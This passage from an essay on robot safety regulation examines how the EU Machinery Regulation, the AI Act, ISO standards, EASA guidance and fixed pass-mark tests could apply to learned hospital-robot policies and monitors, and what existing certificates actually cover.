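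The policy causes most of the difficult hazards, but its function is to deliver trays, not reduce risk, so the manufacturer could probably put it on the market without an outside assessment. The manufacturer might need one, however, if it added a learned monitor to make the robot safer. The rule could discourage some useful protection, but it also stops companies from selling an unreliable monitor as a safety device without an independent check.

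The law still covers the policy in part. The manufacturer must assess its hazards. According to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's agency for safety at work, the manufacturer must also draw up technical documentation and a declaration of conformity. The regulation has special requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and they must allow people to correct the machine at any time and allow it to record data about safety-related decisions. The limit on tasks and space is a requirement about behaviour, but most of the regulation is organised around hazards.

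Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving" is disputed. The test house Intertek (2025) argues that it is, because the network evolved during training and its unpredictable behaviour appears during use. On this reading, most machine-learning parts with a safety function would need an outside assessment. Intertek's reading isn't official, and the company has a commercial interest in it.

On the narrower reading, a system is self-evolving only if it changes after sale. The regulation's wording seems to favour this reading, since it tells manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise later from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, and a frozen network has no further evolution planned. But Intertek's broader reading fits the regulation's purpose better, because an assessor can't check a trained network line by line whether or not it is still learning. A robot with a frozen monitor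 and one whose monitor learns on the ward both need behavioural evidence, though the second needs it repeatedly.

The meaning of "self-evolving" could also decide whether an AI safety component has to meet a second set of requirements, under the EU's AI Act, on matters such as data quality and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes such a component as high-risk, and therefore subject to these requirements, if the machinery rules require a third party to assess it. The EU has since amended the Act, but the duty to obtain an outside assessment comes from the Machinery Regulation itself.

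### Robot standards and aircraft guidance

Standards fill in the details that the machinery law leaves open. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, still starts from hazards and sets reliability requirements for the safety functions that control them. It also limits how hard a robot working next to people may press or strike different parts of the body. Engineers check these limits by measuring the contact. This is narrow behavioural evidence, because it can show that the arm hits a hand gently enough but not that the policy had a good reason to move the arm there.

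ISO is also preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively, and aims to publish it in 2028. Such a standard has to address the fail-passive gap, because these robots can fall when they lose power. Until it is published, manufacturers of walking robots have to apply standards written mainly for machines that stand still safely without power.

A draft plan in China calls for at least 100 standards on humanoid robots by 2028, but it is hard to tell from that number what evidence the standards will require. Standards for joints, batteries and connectors would help manufacturers buy compatible parts and compare their quality, but a robot built from approved parts could still make mistakes, such as picking up the wrong patient's tray.

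Aircraft regulators have mostly extended their process rules to cover learning. The European aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance in 2024 that calls this "learning assurance". Developers must justify and check their data, manage the training, test the trained model and verify that the version installed in the aircraft still behaves as it should. The data and training records are evidence of process, and the tests are evidence of behaviour. Together they replace some of the evidence that code coverage provides under DO-178C.

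EASA's guidance covers only models that stop learning before use, and only systems that assist people or work with them. It therefore doesn't offer a route to approval for a learned system that flies an aircraft without human oversight. In late 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications based on this work. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards with industry, have been drafting a joint standard for developing learned components. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

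### What existing certificates cover

In a 2025 survey with 41 respondents, 24 per cent of their systems, or about ten, had gone through certification. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 39 per cent, even if they were a random sample.

A certificate may also cover much less than a buyer assumes. SGS Fimko's certificate for the MR-1 covers only the arm and its safety functions. The company that installs the arm still has to assess the gripper, the object it carries and the task. If the arm holds a knife, its certificate can remain valid, but the installation as a whole would need very different protection.

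TÜV Rheinland's electrical, mechanical and functional checks on the A3 Ultra are useful, since a humanoid can give someone a shock or trap their fingers. But they don't cover whether its learned behaviour is safe around patients. A hospital that wants to know this should ask the manufacturer for the certificate's scope, the software version it applies to and evidence for everything the certificate doesn't cover.

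### The case for fixed tests

A regulator could avoid much of this uncertainty by setting tests with clear pass marks, as American vehicle standards do. Federal law requires these standards to be objective, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must be able to tell whether they comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules about internal processes set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of whoever applies them.

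Fixed tests also treat manufacturers equally. Under the proposed UN guidance, one carmaker could choose a reference driver with slow reactions while another chose a stricter model of careful behaviour. Mutual recognition makes such differences more serious, because a lenient decision in one country could put cars on the roads of many others. Britain's representative explained, in reply to a question from Switzerland, that the competencies required by Regulation No. 185 apply only to authorities that grant approvals, not to those in countries that accept them. Regulators have set up workshops to compare their interpretations, which may reduce differences between approvals, but a shared pass mark would reduce them more.

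Staged tests also cost less than reviewing a full safety case. Suppose a regulator required the ward robot to stop before touching a dummy in each of 60 staged encounters. A test house could run them in a day or two, while experts would need much longer to review a safety case. A small manufacturer could also rehearse the encounters before paying for the official test.

The test is easy to run partly because it establishes little. Sixty clean runs show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the robot fails in fewer than about 5 per cent of such encounters. A manufacturer could also train its policy on the same dummy until it passed, without making it better at recognising real patients. For some requirements, nobody knows where to set the pass mark. The alliance wants measurable criteria for careful driving, but it describes measuring human driving as an active area of research. A regulator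 that insisted on such criteria today would have to choose a questionable number or wait for that research.

The UN forum has kept fixed tests where they still work. Alongside the new regulations, it amended about 90 existing ones so that they still apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, as UN News reports. A driverless car needs a safety case for its decisions, but that doesn't exempt it from the ordinary rules on equipment.

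Regulators could treat hospital robots the same way. They could set pass marks for stopping distance, contact force and the wristband check, all of which engineers can define and measure. They could then require an independently assessed safety case for the policy's behaviour around patients, whether or not the policy is classed as a safety function. This would probably cost manufacturers more than the Machinery Regulation does, but an outside assessor would examine the policy, which is the hardest part of the robot to trust.
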